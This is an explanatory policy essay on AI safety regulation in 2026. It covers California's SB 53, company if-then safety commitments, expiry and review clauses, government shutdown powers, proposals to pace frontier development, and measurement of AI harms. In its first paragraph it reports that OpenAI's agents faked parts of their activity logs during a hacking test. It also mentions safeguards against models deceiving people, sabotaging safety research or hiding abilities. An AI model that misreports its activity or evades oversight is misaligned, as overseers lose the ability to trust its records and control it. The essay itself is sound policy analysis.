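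In the state's view, the most serious known incident of the year did not have to be reported. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Most of the incidents that the law covers involve injury, death or catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during a hacking test. That is not obviously a test designed to bring out deception, so the state's reading is open to argument. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta triggered no duty under the law either, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

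The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside investigators in on its own terms. The investigators could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to judge whether the company's safeguards had been adequate. A broader reporting duty would not guarantee a better investigation, but the state would have known about the break-in without relying on OpenAI to volunteer the information.

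SB 53's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework has been more useful. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had assigned no tiers to its next three major releases. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, noticed this by comparing the framework with what OpenAI published about the models. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which according to the Midas Project has no assessment for loss of control.

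So disclosure let a small non-profit check on a very large company, as intended. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for OpenAI, and companies write the rules they have to follow. A company that makes a precise promise is easier to catch breaking it than one that promises to "consider" risks, so the law may reward vagueness. A minimum standard for what frameworks contain would help prevent that.

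Staff could fill some of the gaps by speaking up, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma, because the law produces information that later laws can use. The report calls the law a critical first step but argues that the state should receive enough information about serious incidents. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, was on the report's advisory group.

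### Promises that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment requires little of a developer until its condition is met. Anthropic and METR worked out early versions in 2023, and Holden Karnofsky set out the general idea in a September 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. (He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.) In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that customers can't easily get that help from it. People who expect such a model next year can accept this rule, and so can people who think it will never exist, because the skeptics expect to do no more than run the tests. If the danger does come, people will already have agreed on what to do.

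Companies have acted on such thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. But companies have also loosened their commitments. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals did not. In July 2026, KQED reported the Future of Life Institute's warning that many companies were quietly weakening their safety commitments. This is predictable, since a company bound by a promise its rivals haven't made can lose customers when the promise begins to restrict it.

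OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how a commitment works in practice. The trigger in OpenAI's framework was a "high" level of hacking ability, roughly the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or to find and exploit important flaws. OpenAI tested the model with hacking puzzles, known software flaws and simulated networks. The results were inconclusive, but OpenAI treated the model as "high" because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

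According to Fortune (2026), the framework required special safeguards for models with this rating, meant to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It thought this model could not, but it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect ones.

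OpenAI therefore used its own judgment at least three times, when it chose the tests, decided what to do about an unclear result, and interpreted the required response. It was cautious about the rating but lenient about the response, which meant fewer safeguards. An outside body could have made these decisions, perhaps no more accurately, but without a product to launch. A model with the top rating can still be released to customers. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking, its highest level, and released it.

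### Expiry dates, reviews and reserve powers

A government that fears a bad rule will stay in force can give the rule an expiry date. The rule then lapses without a repeal vote if the danger never appears, but legislators can renew it if the danger is real and improve it using what they have learned.

Expiry dates don't always lead legislators to correct a law. In October 2001 the US Congress gave the FBI wider powers to demand business records, in section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, and set them to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed them several times, adding some safeguards in 2006. Many legislators did not know when they voted that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended the mass collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it, and the powers lapsed in 2020. The expiry date forced Congress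 to vote, but legislators made the most important correction only after the leak. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 was supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over after 2000.

American states have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that 36 states had passed laws that would close government agencies on a set date unless legislators renewed them. By then, about a third of those states had repealed or suspended the system. Reviews took a lot of work and often changed little. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff. The Texas review commission says that about 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law, although most of its members are legislators, who presumably avoid recommending what their colleagues would reject. Temporary rules seem to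 get real revisions when it is somebody's job to collect evidence about them.

A review clause is weaker, because the rule continues if nobody acts. The one in SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to key definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer directly. ARI, a campaign group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks updateability", but thinks this matters less in California's legislature, which passes hundreds of bills a year, than it would in Congress.

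Officials can also hold a power in reserve. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and to fine a company that refuses. California may get similar powers. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the resulting recommendations, which include powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

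An unused power costs little beyond staff and drills, though companies may worry about how officials will use it. A shutdown order cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded, and a company may have no reliable way to carry it out. The recommendations address the second problem by requiring companies to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified. Officials may also use the power badly if they have no standard for judging when a model is safe again, as happened with the export controls in June.

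### Two proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown now. If the danger never comes, the main loss is the cost of the research. If it does, governments could already have ways to check one another's promises, much as inspectors already existed when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The plan fails if rival governments refuse to use the tools, and a letter from employees can do little to prevent that.

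Dario Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

If the danger were imaginary, the wait would delay new models considerably for no benefit. If a company normally takes six months between major models and does nothing useful on the next one during the wait, each cycle would take a third to a half longer. The wait may also be too short. For the models of mid-July, a 90-day wait would have ended in mid-October, but METR took until November to judge that they might have crossed Anthropic's warning threshold.

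David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control (Axios, December 2026). The charge fits the plan's outside testing better than its compulsory wait before using a much stronger model. Testing has fixed costs. If it costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 10% for a company with $50 million. The wait would mostly slow the leaders, because they have such models. It would also give competitors time to catch up, which makes it an odd rule for Anthropic to request if it wanted to protect its lead.

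### Counting the harm

Burcu Esmer of the Wharton business school and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas think the debate over AI regulation should focus on measurement rather than speed. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), they say they want a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification. Standard definitions would let people compare companies and years, and verification would make it harder for companies to disclose only what suits them.

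This would be useful even if AI turned out to be fairly safe, because it could show which fears were exaggerated. If reported harms tripled while use grew tenfold, the number of reported harms per use would fall by 70% even though the total rose. Governments also need the help. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* says that far more money and attention go to testing systems before release than to monitoring them afterwards, which still lacks agreed methods and even agreed terms.

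A count of harms gives little information about disasters that have not happened yet, so it would have to include near misses. Verification also depends on who does it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks or protect companies more than people, as might happen if a company could use a lenient assessor's certificate as a defence in court. California recently passed two laws to deal with this. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

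### Paperwork, old thresholds and weak laws

Some critics think disclosure is mostly a distraction. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) argues that audits and assessments do not make companies accountable unless the law also sets enforceable standards and risk limits. SB 53's first year partly supports this, since the clearest apparent lapses have led to arguments about wording. But officials would struggle to set good limits without the information that disclosure provides. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues for starting with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Both arguments can be right if disclosure comes first and somebody has a duty to set standards and limits afterwards.

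Thresholds have gone out of date faster than most people expected. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving non-frontier models. Some of the most capable models may therefore fall outside the reporting duty less than a year after it began.

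Bommasani and colleagues anticipated the problem. They called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends using such technical stand-ins sparingly and aiming rules at how people use AI. Rules of that kind would work for hiring software, but they would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customers.

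SB 53 avoids some of the burden on small firms by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California chose to wait on similar rules for smaller developers, although legislators acknowledged in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

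The worry that weak laws will displace strong ones is harder to dismiss. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that weak regulation is as bad as none and calls for firm bans on the worst abuses. New York's experience gives the worry some support. Its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, cut the maximum first fine to $1 million and removed the ban. Illinois, by contrast, used SB 53 as a model and added compulsory audits. Other states can still go further than a modest state law, but they could lose that freedom if Congress passed a modest federal law and barred states from passing their own.
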